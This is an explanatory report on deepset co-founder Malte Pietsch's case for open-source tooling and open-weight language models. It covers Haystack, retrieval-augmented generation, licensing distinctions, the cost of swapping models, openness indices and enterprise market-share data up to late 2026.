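# Malte Pietsch's case for open-source and open-weight language models

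## Malte Pietsch, deepset and the meanings of "open"

Malte Pietsch is co-founder and chief technology officer of deepset, a Berlin company that makes software for building applications on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. He also helped create Haystack, the free framework at the centre of deepset's business. Since early 2023 Pietsch has publicly argued that companies have good reason to use several models, including ones they download and run themselves, and that no single provider such as OpenAI will serve everybody. He has worked in the field for about a decade, and his company's product sells better if he is right.

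### From consulting to Haystack

Pietsch works in natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of human language. He took a master's degree at the Technical University of Munich, did research at Carnegie Mellon University and then worked as a data scientist for several startups, according to a conference biography, Berlin Buzzwords' *Malte Pietsch*. One was plista, where he worked from 2016 to 2018, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. Milos Rusic, who came to deepset from predictive maintenance for railways, told the podcast Open Source Data that he was drawn into language technology by a co-founder who had worked on it in 2016 and 2017, for uses such as recommendation engines and online advertising. The co-founder's name is garbled in the transcript, and the dates fit Pietsch but don't rule out the third founder, Timo Möller.

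The three started deepset in 2018. Rusic is chief executive, and Möller was head of machine learning in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deepset, creator of the open-source NLP framework Haystack, raises $14M*. In the podcast interview *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*, Pietsch recalls that they began with about €5,000 in the bank and no outside investors, and lived on consulting work, building custom machine-learning systems for large companies. They had several product ideas and did not want to commit the company to just one. Startup Engineering's *Deepset*, the notes to an early podcast with Pietsch, names Siemens, Airbus and the publisher Springer Nature as clients.

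Pietsch places the turning point during the Airbus project, when Google released its first transformer model (the type of neural network that GPT models also use) and the deepset team trained it further on Airbus's technical language. The model was presumably BERT, which *Solving Today. Building Tomorrow*, deepset's own account of its history, places at the start of the story. Google had put BERT online for anyone to download, so deepset's business began with a model that Google had paid to train and then given away, several years before "open-weight" became a common label. Pietsch later published a German version of BERT, along with FARM, a framework for adapting such models to new tasks.

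Consulting turned out to be very profitable, but Pietsch says the founders gave it up to build a product, knowing that continuing to consult might have been easier financially. Rusic describes the consulting years as research, in which deepset built custom software to find out what the solutions had in common.

The result was Haystack. Sources disagree on its launch date. The investor Balderton (2024) dates it to December 2019, deepset's own timeline gives 2020, and Pietsch remembers it as two or three years after the company began. An early version of the code followed by a later official release would explain most of the difference, but that is a guess. Developers adopted Haystack quickly, and Pietsch counts Netflix among the early users and contributors.

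### What the software does

Haystack is an orchestration framework, meaning software that connects models, databases and other parts into one application. According to Real Python's *Haystack*, an independent description from October 2026, a "component" does one job, such as fetching documents or sending a prompt to a model, and a "pipeline" connects components into a graph that fixes how data flows between them. Instead of using Haystack, developers can write the connecting code themselves or use a competing framework, the most similar being LangChain and LlamaIndex.

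A common thing to build with it is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model on its own answers from whatever its training left in it, so it knows nothing about a company's internal files, and it can be fluently wrong. In a RAG system, software first searches a collection of documents for passages that bear on the question. It then hands the model both the question and the passages, and the model writes an answer from them. Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the firm gives: the system finds the right page of the staff handbook, and the model turns it into a sentence. When Pietsch explained the method to RedMonk, a firm of software-industry analysts, he added that users can trace an answer back to the documents behind it. (If the search step fetches the wrong page, of course, the model will happily write its answer from that.)

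The passages therefore have to be sent to wherever the model runs, which matters for everything Pietsch says about open models. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, a page of the customer's confidential files is briefly on those servers too.

### A free framework and a paid platform

Haystack is free to use. deepset makes its money from related products and services, mainly a platform that it launched in April 2022 as deepset Cloud and now sells as the Haystack Enterprise Platform. Customers can run the platform themselves or have deepset host it. deepset also sells Haystack Enterprise Starter, which provides expert support, templates and deployment guides to companies that stay on the free framework, according to the package page for deepset's *haystack-ai*.

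On Open Source Data, Rusic explains why customers pay for deepset's platform when the Haystack framework is free. The founders first thought that people lacked only the technical parts and would build applications once Haystack supplied them. They then found that customers could not tell how good their applications were, or whether it was safe to put them in front of users. The platform provides tools for checking both. Pietsch puts more emphasis on saving labour. He says teams can try many pipeline designs, deploy one with roughly one click and monitor its quality afterwards, without spending time on scaling processors or syncing data. He cites Databricks as the model, which sells a commercial platform around the free data-processing engine Spark.

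Pietsch calls the way deepset sells its platform the "sandwich motion". The developers who know and like Haystack typically can't approve the purchase of a platform, so deepset's salespeople talk to product owners and heads of business units about what they want to build. Those managers eventually ask their developers whether the technology is any good, and the developers, who have often already tried the free version, vouch for it. deepset needs the approval of both groups. The podcast's publisher praised the approach as a lesson for other founders in *DeepSet’s ‘Sandwich Motion’* but gave no sales figures, so it is unclear how well it works.

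Pietsch says deepset was thinking about the commercial product "more or less from day one" after Haystack took off, and that the founders sought advice from people behind Elastic, NGINX and Databricks, all companies that grew out of open-source projects. He also says the free framework works as marketing, because it makes the company known and lets buyers see what they are getting. Deepset both believes in open software and uses it as a sales channel, and the two are compatible.

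The business also gives Pietsch a stake in how the market for models turns out. A neutral layer between customers and models is much less useful to a customer who wants one model and can call its supplier directly than to one with five models, two of them in its own data centre. Balderton, which led a $30 million investment in deepset in 2023, promoted the company on this point, as a way for organisations to "stay model-agnostic" without depending on a single proprietary model.

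Deepset's commercial stake in a market of many models is easy to overstate. Even if one model dominated, somebody would have to clean the documents, fill the database and check the answers, and Haystack does those jobs too. The stake is also in variety more than in openness, because Haystack connects to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as to models on the customer's own machines, and deepset can charge for its platform whichever the customer picks. Pietsch's prediction of a market of many models therefore needs support from people who don't sell software that connects customers to models. His reports of what customers ask for are worth more, because deepset hears those requests first-hand, though only from the sort of company that calls deepset.

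### Open code, open weights and closed services

People in this debate use "open" for several different things, and Pietsch is no exception.

The term "open source" has a settled meaning for software. The source code is public, and its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Haystack is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, has approved that licence. A bank can download Haystack, alter it and run it indefinitely without paying deepset, and a rival can build a competing product on it.

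But Haystack doesn't include a language model. Real Python notes that it doesn't serve models or provide serious data storage, so users bring their own. deepset's *haystack-ai 3.2.0* (2026) lists OpenAI's software library for accessing OpenAI models among its required packages. A company can therefore build an application on Haystack's fully open framework and still send every question to a closed model in someone else's data centre.

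"Open" is harder to define for models, because source code is not the main thing that makes a model what it is. Training produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a bit further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, as deepset did for Airbus. But the weights alone don't reveal what data went into them or how the developer processed it, so people distinguish between open-weight and open-source models. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, whatever else the developer discloses. An open-source model must also have a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, and come with enough of the code and enough information about the data for people to do so in practice.

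The second term got an official definition only recently. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) describes an August 2025 presentation on the first ten months of its Open Source AI Definition, so version 1.0 dates from the autumn of 2024. Before then, there was no agreed standard for calling a model "open-source".

Meta's Llama models are open-weight but not open-source. Companies can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and fine-tune them, and Meta cannot remotely disable their copies. However, Meta wrote its own licence for the models. Since Llama 2, the terms have included an acceptable-use policy and a requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release ask Meta for permission. Meta has also not published the training data.

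In the RedMonk interview, the host mentions "local open source models, like LLaMA", and Pietsch adopts the label, listing LLaMA among the open-source alternatives to OpenAI. Nearly everyone used the term that way in spring 2023, but the LLaMA available then was the first version, which Meta had licensed only for non-commercial research, so a business could not have put it into a product under those terms. When Pietsch calls a model "open source", it is safest to read this as "open-weight". Whether a company may use the model depends on its particular licence.

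The least open arrangement is a closed API, such as the one OpenAI uses to offer its GPT models. An API (application programming interface) lets one program call another, so the customer's software sends text to the provider and gets text back. The provider keeps the weights, sets the price, decides which versions to keep running and determines what fine-tuning, if any, customers can do.

A model is closed because customers can use it only through its provider and licensed partners, not because it is served through an API. Cloud companies also rent out Llama models through APIs, and many firms that use open-weight models never handle the weight files. But a Llama customer that leaves its host can move the same model to another host or run it on its own hardware.

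The case for open tooling like Haystack is separate from the case for open-weight models like Llama. A company could adopt open tooling and still use OpenAI's models for everything, or run Llama on its own servers with a proprietary vendor's tools. Pietsch supports both kinds of openness and moves freely between them, which is natural in conversation, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

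### Where Pietsch has spoken

For somebody with a view on a much-argued subject, Pietsch has left a thin trail. Five appearances since ChatGPT's release matter most:

- **RedMonk, about April 2023.** A video interview with a transcript. Pietsch mentions that the model Vicuna came out "two days ago", which gives the approximate date. deepset sponsored the video. The interviewer, RedMonk's co-founder James Governor, had also supplied a friendly quote about Haystack for a press release that deepset put out a year earlier. The transcript has slips, such as "Dall-e from Databricks", where Pietsch must have meant Databricks' model Dolly.
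- **The Data Exchange, 16 November 2023.** A 50-minute podcast. The episode listing, The Data Exchange's *Orchestration for LLM and RAG applications* (2023), gives the subject and Pietsch's role but none of his arguments.
- **Frontlines, apparently 2024.** This is *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*, the source for much of the company history above. It carries no date, but Pietsch says deepset is more than six years old and speaks of the first year after ChatGPT as "last year". The introduction wrongly makes him chief executive, and the transcript is rough: "NLP" comes out as "nap" and deepset Cloud as "ViPsat cloud".
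- **Deutschlandfunk, by February 2025.** An interview in German with the public radio broadcaster about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The notice, deepset's *The European AI Act* (2025), is dated 6 February and has one sentence on the topic.
- **AI_dev Europe, 28 August 2025.** A fifteen-minute keynote at an open-source AI conference in Amsterdam. The schedule entry, AI_dev Europe's *Keynote Malte Pietsch* (2025), has neither a title nor an abstract.

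Only the RedMonk and Frontlines transcripts quote Pietsch at length. Both hosts are sympathetic and never press him for figures. Frontlines is mostly about building a company, so this report relies mainly on RedMonk for his views on models. That interview dates from a few hectic months after ChatGPT appeared. Older recordings exist, including podcasts from April 2020 and January 2022 listed on deepset's site, but hardly any business was then choosing between OpenAI and an open alternative.

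Rusic and deepset's press office have said more than Pietsch has, particularly about "sovereign AI", the company's main sales term since 2025. Company announcements are weak evidence of the views of Pietsch, its technology chief, though he may well agree with them fully.

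## Why Pietsch expects no single model provider to dominate

Pietsch's fullest argument on record against a "model monopoly" takes up a few minutes in the middle of the RedMonk interview. He doesn't present it as a formal argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Some company data is too sensitive to send to an outside provider, and some of it may not leave the company's own network at all.
2. OpenAI's models sit behind OpenAI's API, so they can't serve uses that depend on such data.
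3. Models that a company can run itself exist, and they are good enough to be useful.
4. So the market will divide into segments, as the cloud market did, and companies have good reason to use several models.

Pietsch says his customers find OpenAI "perfectly fine" for some uses, and he answers no when the host, James Governor, asks whether OpenAI is about to be disrupted. But the customers he has in mind (private equity firms, banks, aircraft manufacturers) typically also have uses they keep away from OpenAI, and these tend to be closest to their core business. He adds that another model may do some jobs better, which would be a reason to use several models even if all of them were closed. His forecast is for "one year from now", meaning spring 2024.

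Step 4 claims more than the earlier steps support. If some data can't go to OpenAI, then OpenAI can't have the whole market, but it could still have 90% of it. The share left for others depends on how much corporate work involves restricted data, and Pietsch gives no figure. Governor suggested that the obstacle was legal, and Pietsch agreed without naming a law. Data protection law often lets a company use an outside processor under the right contract, so much of the restriction Pietsch describes was probably company policy, which is easier to change than law. Companies did have some reason for caution. In *Haptics, Hallucinations, Retrieval-Augmentation and a multi-model LLM future*, the post that accompanied the video, Governor (2023) mentions that Samsung engineers had just leaked source code by using ChatGPT and that Italy had banned the service.

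The cloud comparison also supports the case for open models less than it might seem. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take roughly 60% of spending on cloud infrastructure, while open-source software for running a private cloud has remained niche. By that precedent, the model market could have several providers, all of them closed. Governor likes the comparison, but he also remarks that "Multi sounds good when you're not the market leader." He was writing about Amazon, but the remark also applies to deepset, which sells the layer between customers and models.

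### The publisher who called before Christmas

Pietsch's best example is a man, probably in his eighties, who owns a German family business more than a century old. He contacted deepset a few days before Christmas 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT felt to him like the arrival of the internet, and he wanted to add something like it to his product. He insisted on meeting so soon that a deepset founder on parental leave had to deal with it.

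Governor, but not Pietsch, calls the business a legal publisher and says that the owner wanted to do this "without giving his own information away". Pietsch seems to count the owner among the customers with highly sensitive data, but he never says what deepset built for him, or on which model.

The table below illustrates how Pietsch's rule, that the data behind a use dictates the choice of model, might work for such a publisher. The three uses are invented.

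| Use | What the model sees | Options in early 2023 | Options in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of new court rulings for a free newsletter | Public documents | Any model, including OpenAI's | Any model |
| A service that answers questions from the firm's own legal commentaries | The content that the firm sells | OpenAI's API if the owner trusts its terms, otherwise a local model | As before, plus closed or open-weight models in a European data centre |
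| An assistant that reads subscribers' case files | Secrets that lawyers have a duty to protect | Only a local model, if subscribers insist that files stay in-house | A local open-weight model, or a closed one that the vendor installs on site |

No law stops the publisher from sending its own commentaries to OpenAI. But a RAG system sends a few passages with every question, and over a year these could add up to much of the catalogue. Whether that matters depends on what the provider is allowed to do with the text and whether the publisher trusts the contract, so two sensible publishers could decide differently. The case files leave much less room for judgement, and for those the publisher would have had the weakest models to choose from in early 2023.

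### What changed between December and April

Pietsch tells Governor that from December to February he felt that "OpenAI is going to dominate the world", or at least the market for models, but that by the time of the interview he could see it "a bit clearer". Vicuna's developers announced their model on 30 March 2023, which dates the recording to about the start of April. Governor published the interview on 26 April.

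Four models came out in between, all within about five weeks. Meta released LLaMA in late February, Stanford researchers followed with Alpaca in mid-March and Databricks with Dolly later that month, and then a group from Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon announced Vicuna. Pietsch names all four. He doesn't say outright that they changed his mind, but that is the natural reading. Banks were just as secretive in December as in April, so steps 1 and 2 had not changed, but step 3 had.

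The French company Mistral, now the usual European example of an open-weight developer, played no part in this. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) dates Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, to September 2023 and Llama 2 to July of that year. No comment by Pietsch on either release has been found, though he may well have discussed them on The Data Exchange that November. In *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*, he describes checking each morning who had released what overnight, but he names neither model.

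### What the $300 paid for

Pietsch tells Governor that training many of these models "is not as expensive as one might think", because the fine-tuning had cost only $300 or $400. The developers' own figures are close to that. The Stanford team started from the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, and had an OpenAI model write 52,000 sample instructions with answers, which cost less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on these for three hours on eight A100 data-centre chips, for under $100. Vicuna's developers used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and put the training cost of their 13-billion-parameter version at around $300.

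But in both cases somebody else had paid for the expensive part. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours. Meta's LLaMA paper reports 82,432 chip-hours for the underlying 7-billion-parameter model, about 3,400 times as many, and just over a million for the largest version. At one or two dollars per chip-hour, training the largest version would cost between one and two million dollars, before counting failed experiments or salaries. Pietsch knew the difference, since he specifies "the fine tuning part" and is starting to contrast it with the larger budget when Governor interrupts. Still, his figure is the price of adapting a model that Meta had given away, and it is little evidence of whether anyone would keep giving such models away.

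LLaMA's research-only licence also put Alpaca and Vicuna off limits to the banks and manufacturers in Pietsch's argument. Alpaca's developers ruled out commercial use partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to build competing models from its output. Pietsch says that the models he listed build on LLaMA, but Databricks had built Dolly on GPT-J, an older model free for commercial use. It had trained Dolly on Alpaca's data, however, so OpenAI's terms were a problem for Dolly too. On 12 April, about a fortnight after the interview, Databricks released Dolly 2.0, a weak model that anyone could use commercially, with training examples written by Databricks employees.

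In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues showed more clearly how weak such models were in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned a series of open models on ChatGPT's output, varying model size and the amount of data. Human raters were impressed at first, and judged about 70% of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, more imitation data closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, whereas starting from a stronger base model did help. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without much of its ability. Pietsch had said that Dolly was "recreating most of the GPT experience", but it too reproduced ChatGPT's style more than its ability.

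This objection is less damaging to the uses deepset cares about than to open models in general. In a RAG system, the facts come from the retrieved documents, so a model with little factual knowledge can still be useful if its reading comprehension is good. Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation worked much better when the training data targeted one narrow task, and companies often want a model for just such a task.

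Both objections soon became much weaker. Meta allowed most businesses to use Llama 2, and Mistral released its 7B model under the same permissive licence as Haystack. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls the largest Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier. If that is right, Pietsch made his forecast three months before step 3 was true of strong models. He guessed well about the direction of open models, though the models available at the time gave him little evidence.

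### Closed models on the customer's side

Step 2 has held up less well. Even in early 2023, Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so a company that already trusted Microsoft with its email could use GPT without dealing with OpenAI directly. *Running an open-source LLM in 2025*, a guide from the software company Mozilla.ai, lists Azure as a standard way to use OpenAI's models and Amazon's Bedrock service as one for Anthropic's Claude. Customers of such clouds can often choose the region where the model runs, and OpenAI began offering business customers data storage in Europe in 2025. That year Google also began selling Gemini for machines in the customer's own data centre, including ones with no internet connection.

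So some closed models can now be used with data that must stay in-house, depending on the vendor and on what the customer will pay. The vendor still sets the terms for running a closed model on site, and a European data centre may still belong to an American company, which matters for the argument about sovereignty. But these objections differ from the one Pietsch made in 2023.

Running an open-weight model in-house is harder than downloading it. According to the Mozilla.ai guide, DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 500 gigabytes of memory, when the best-equipped MacBook Pro had 128. The biggest models have grown since then, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the investor Tunguz notes. Companies can shrink a model to fit smaller machines, which lowers its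 quality somewhat, or rent it from a hosting firm. Renting is easiest, but it again sends data outside the company, so it doesn't help with Pietsch's most sensitive uses.

### How far behind the open models are

Tunguz recalls that in 2023 closed models led "by an enormous margin" in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The margin is now much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the current best open-weight model on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison excludes models that labs haven't released, so open-weight models are probably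 further behind the best models in existence.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI's own index puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a wider gap for computer security work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. That difference casts doubt on the shorter estimates because it suggests that developers of open models tune them, deliberately or not, to the public tests. A company's own documents, which those developers have not seen, may therefore be a better match for the private tests.

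Still, a lag of three or even ten months hardly matters for answering questions from a staff handbook, because a model that can already do this won't lose the ability when better models come out. The lag matters for tasks that the best models can only just do. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks" while open ones catch up on the old ones.

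The gap that matters for Pietsch's argument is between the best closed model and the best model that a cautious company can run on its own machines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, on another widely used index, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortfall.

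### Who uses what

The prediction that companies would use several models has held up well. In a 2026 developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production.

Databricks, the company behind Dolly, publishes figures from its Unity Gateway, a service businesses use to send requests to many models. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that 64% of the companies on it had used a single provider in July 2026, and 28% by early November. Part of this drop comes from the method, because Databricks counts every provider a company has tried since 20 July, even once, so a company's count can never fall. Databricks also sells the gateway and profits when customers want more than one model.

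Whether any provider dominates is harder to say, because the firms that publish market shares often have stakes in the providers. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and its report *2026* (2026) gives Anthropic 55% of what companies spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. In January, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, published a survey of 100 large companies in which OpenAI had about 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder. Each investor's figures put its own company first. The surveys differ in date and in what they count, so both could be accurate, but neither should settle the question alone.

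They do agree that a few closed providers take most of the money. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Andreessen Horowitz's Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) describe "an emerging oligopoly" and say that predictions of a market evened out by many rivals were wrong. Pietsch was right about OpenAI, which has lost market share since he spoke. According to an earlier Menlo report, summarised in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. Open models were not the main reason, because most of that business went to Anthropic and Google, whose leading models are also closed.

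Menlo puts open models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. The spending share is low mostly because open models are cheap, so it makes them look more marginal than they are. 观察者网 (2026), in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*, a Chinese news report on the same study, gives average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would come to almost exactly 4% of the bill.

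Low prices also seem to be driving the recent growth. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models handled 56% of all tokens in August 2026 on a gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of Kong, another gateway company, told Axios that use had surged because flagship models are "too expensive". Pietsch mentions the low cost of training open models in the RedMonk interview, but doesn't argue that companies will choose them because they are cheaper to run.

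His own reason, sensitive data, is difficult to test with these numbers because gateways count requests that companies send to hosted models. The customer Pietsch had in mind, a bank that runs an open-weight model behind its own firewall, usually won't show up in Vercel's or Databricks' traffic.

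## Open tooling: swapping vendors, inspecting systems and customising them

A bank that runs one model behind its own firewall and rents another from OpenAI needs software to connect both to its documents and staff. Pietsch wants that software to be open too. He told RedMonk that developers who use Haystack "don't need to place any early technology bets", and gave the example of a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. A team can build its prototype on one and move to another before launch without changing the application's logic. Governor then extended the claim to models, and Pietsch agreed. deepset now tells customers on its product page, *The Platform for Sovereign AI*, that they can swap models and providers "without rewriting code".

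Vector databases are easier to swap than language models, though. Two databases that hold the same vectors should return nearly the same passages for a question, because both rank passages by the same arithmetic. But different language models write different answers to the same prompt, and one model's answers may be much worse than another's.

### Replacing a hosted model with a local one

Take the German legal publisher again, and suppose that he has built his question-answering service on OpenAI's API. He now wants a version that reads subscribers' case files on his own servers. (The details here are invented.)

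A Haystack application of this kind has two pipelines. The indexing pipeline splits the documents into passages. An embedder, which is a small model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The pipeline saves the passages and their vectors in a document store. The query pipeline runs whenever a subscriber asks a question. It embeds the question the same way, and a retriever fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A prompt builder puts the question and the passages into a template with instructions such as answering only from the supplied text and citing the paragraph. Finally, a generator sends the prompt to the language model and returns the answer.

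*Haystack 2.0*, in which deepset presents the framework's current design, lists being "technology agnostic" as a requirement. To swap the model, the developer replaces the generator. The local generator takes a prompt and returns text just as the OpenAI one did, so the document store, the retriever and the wiring between them can stay as they are. This part may take ten minutes.

Haystack is only partly responsible for making models easy to switch, because many suppliers now copy OpenAI's interface. DeepSeek modelled its API on OpenAI's, according to the *DeepSeek V3* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a university-run catalogue of models. Popular programs for running models locally offer the same interface. Developers can therefore often switch models without Haystack by changing a web address and a model name.

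It takes longer to get the new model to do the job as well as the old one. Developers tune their prompts to one model by trial and error, and another model may not follow the instruction to cite paragraphs. Models also differ in the markup they need around each message. Staying with the same supplier doesn't avoid this. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *GPT-OSS*, a review for the German technology site heise, Winkler reports that it came with "a new approach to prompting".

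The context limit, the amount of text a model can take in at once, may shrink as well. Suppose the publisher's prompts contain 40 passages of 500 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens. A large hosted model handles that easily. But longer prompts use more memory, so the administrator of the publisher's own server may have capped them at 16,000 tokens. Some programs reject a prompt that is too long, while others drop part of it without warning, possibly the passage with the answer. The developer can send fewer passages, but then the retriever has to rank the right one higher, so changing the generator means work on the retriever too.

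Swapping models is harder in agents, which are applications where the model can call tools, such as a search of court records. The model requests a tool by writing its name and inputs in the format it was trained to use, which varies between models. Haystack can pass these requests along in a common form, but only if the software running the local model recognises the format. Otherwise the request appears in the chat as ordinary text and the search never runs. Even when the format is recognised, the new model may still pick the wrong tool.

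It is easy to forget the embedder when switching vendors. If the publisher had also been using OpenAI's embedder, it would still be sending every case file to OpenAI after replacing only the generator. Vectors from different embedders aren't comparable, so changing the embedder means re-embedding the whole collection.

Then somebody has to check whether the result is good enough. Say the publisher's editors have written 200 test questions, and OpenAI's model gets 180 right and the local model 172. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the editors would need to write more questions or look closely at the ones where the two models disagree. Haystack saves developers much of the rewriting but little of this testing, which is probably more work. Pietsch's claim about "technology bets" is therefore sound for code and databases. Choosing a model is still a bet, though the framework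 makes it a smaller one.

### Haystack as a dependency

A company that builds on Haystack has also placed an early technology bet on Haystack.

deepset's own history shows the risk. In 2023, the year Pietsch spoke to RedMonk, the company decided to redesign the framework from the ground up, as the deepset engineer Cerza recounts in *Haystack 2.0* (2024), the abstract of a talk about the rewrite. Cerza concedes that releases with breaking changes "can be disruptive to a community" but considers them sometimes necessary. Another deepset talk, by Pippi (2024), describes "rethinking many of the original abstractions". The redesign had a good reason. An agent typically loops until it has finished its task, and the old pipelines couldn't easily loop, whereas those in Haystack 2.0 can. Still, a team with a working application on the old version had to rewrite its pipelines or stay on a version with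 no future.

Because Haystack's code is open, its users could carry on without deepset if the company abandoned the project. That is an advantage over a closed API, whose provider can retire a model that customers rely on.

But a licence to maintain the code is only useful to someone who can maintain it. Haystack connects to many outside services whose owners keep changing their interfaces, so an abandoned copy would gradually stop working. A bank could hire engineers to prevent that, but a family publishing house probably couldn't. Switching to LangChain or LlamaIndex is laborious too, because a team would have to rewrite its Haystack pipelines. Both the expense and the work of leaving can lock a team in, and open code reduces the expense much more than the work.

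The reply is even weaker for deepset's paying customers. deepset describes its Enterprise Platform as an "operational layer built on top of Haystack open-source". A customer who cancels can keep running Haystack but must replace that layer, including the tools for checking whether a swap has worked.

### What "transparent" covers

Pietsch also defends openness as a form of transparency. In *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*, he says that Haystack works as marketing partly because deepset is "very transparent in our technology". This transparency also helps developers, who can read Haystack's code to see how an application selects passages and what instructions it sends to the model. Pietsch also told RedMonk that users of a RAG system can trace an answer back to its source documents.

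A Haystack application that sends its prompts to OpenAI has the same readable code as one that runs Llama, and it can show the same list of sources. Readable code and visible sources are therefore good reasons to choose open tooling and RAG, but not to choose an open model over a closed one.

Tracing an answer to its sources shows only which passages the model received, a limit Pietsch didn't mention. The model may still have misread them or answered from memory. But a lawyer can check the answer against the cited paragraph, which is much better than having no source.

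Open models can offer two further kinds of transparency, downloadable weights and disclosed training data. With the weights, a company can keep the same version for years and test it as often as it likes, but nobody can learn what the model knows by reading billions of numbers. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) call the weights "the most inscrutable component". Some questions require the training data. The publisher, for instance, couldn't tell from the weights whether a developer had already trained its model on his commentaries.

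Dingemanse and Liesenfeld launched the European Open Source AI Index to record such differences. It is a non-profit project at Radboud University in the Netherlands, where a small team of academics and volunteers grades models on availability, documentation and access. The table summarises the index's entries for *Apertus*, *OLMo*, *GPT OSS*, *DeepSeek V3*, *Kimi K2.5* and *Mistral Large 3*. The entries date from between August 2025 and April 2026. The last column gives the index's performance class for each model, which is Limited, Full or Latest.

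| Model | Weights | Training data | Training code | Performance class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Released | Released | Released | Full |
| OLMo 3.1 (Allen Institute for AI) | Released | Released | Released | Full |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Released | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded | Latest |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) | Released | Proprietary | Sparse, with examples for running the model | Latest |
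| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Final version only | Nothing recorded | None | Latest |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Released | No information | None | Latest |

All six models have downloadable weights, but only two come with their training data. Those two are in the lower performance class, so a company that insists on seeing the data gives up some quality. Age doesn't explain the difference, since OLMo 3.1 came out a year after DeepSeek V3.

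As of 27 August 2026, the full list on the European Open Source AI Index has about 120 systems, apparently ordered from most to least open. Apertus and OLMo are among the first four. gpt-oss is near the middle, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3 are further down, and Alibaba's Qwen is close to the bottom. Vicuna and Dolly, two of the models that impressed Pietsch in 2023, rank above gpt-oss, so openness has not kept up with capability since then. Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, comes last. Proton promoted it as open, but the index lists its underlying model as undisclosed.

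Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks models, also ranks OLMo highest in its openness index, with a score of 89. It gave Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 a 67 for releasing datasets and detailed training reports along with the weights.

How much the missing training data matters depends on what a company wants to find out. The publisher can test Mistral's model on his own 200 questions without knowing how Mistral trained it. Liesenfeld (2025), who accuses Mistral of "open-washing", therefore goes too far on performance in arguing that without documented data "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". But the publisher couldn't rule out that a model scored well on a public test because it had seen the questions in training. Researchers can check OLMo's training data for such questions. Willison (2025) quotes the Allen Institute's description of Olmo 3 as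 a model whose reasoning people can trace "back to the data and training decisions that produced them". That kind of tracing concerns why a model behaves as it does, whereas the kind Pietsch described uses RAG to show which page a particular answer came from.

Even the most open developers leave gaps in what they disclose. *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave grades of C and C+ to the public summary of training data for the newer Apertus models. The grades cover only this summary, and Apertus's developers have published far more.

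### Adapting models to German

Pietsch says in *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools* that teams should spend their time "customizing the behavior of the use case". Much of that work consists of choosing components, rewriting prompts and improving the search, all of which teams can do with a closed model. Only changing the model itself requires its weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

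Pietsch may have said more about this in his later talks, but little of their content is public. According to its abstract, his online talk *Haystack 2.0* (September 2024) was to cover "the need for customizability, simple abstractions" and lessons from thousands of open-source users, but the abstract doesn't include the lessons. The title of the Amsterdam keynote of August 2025, *The AI Cocktail*, suggests a mixture of models or components, but that is only a guess.

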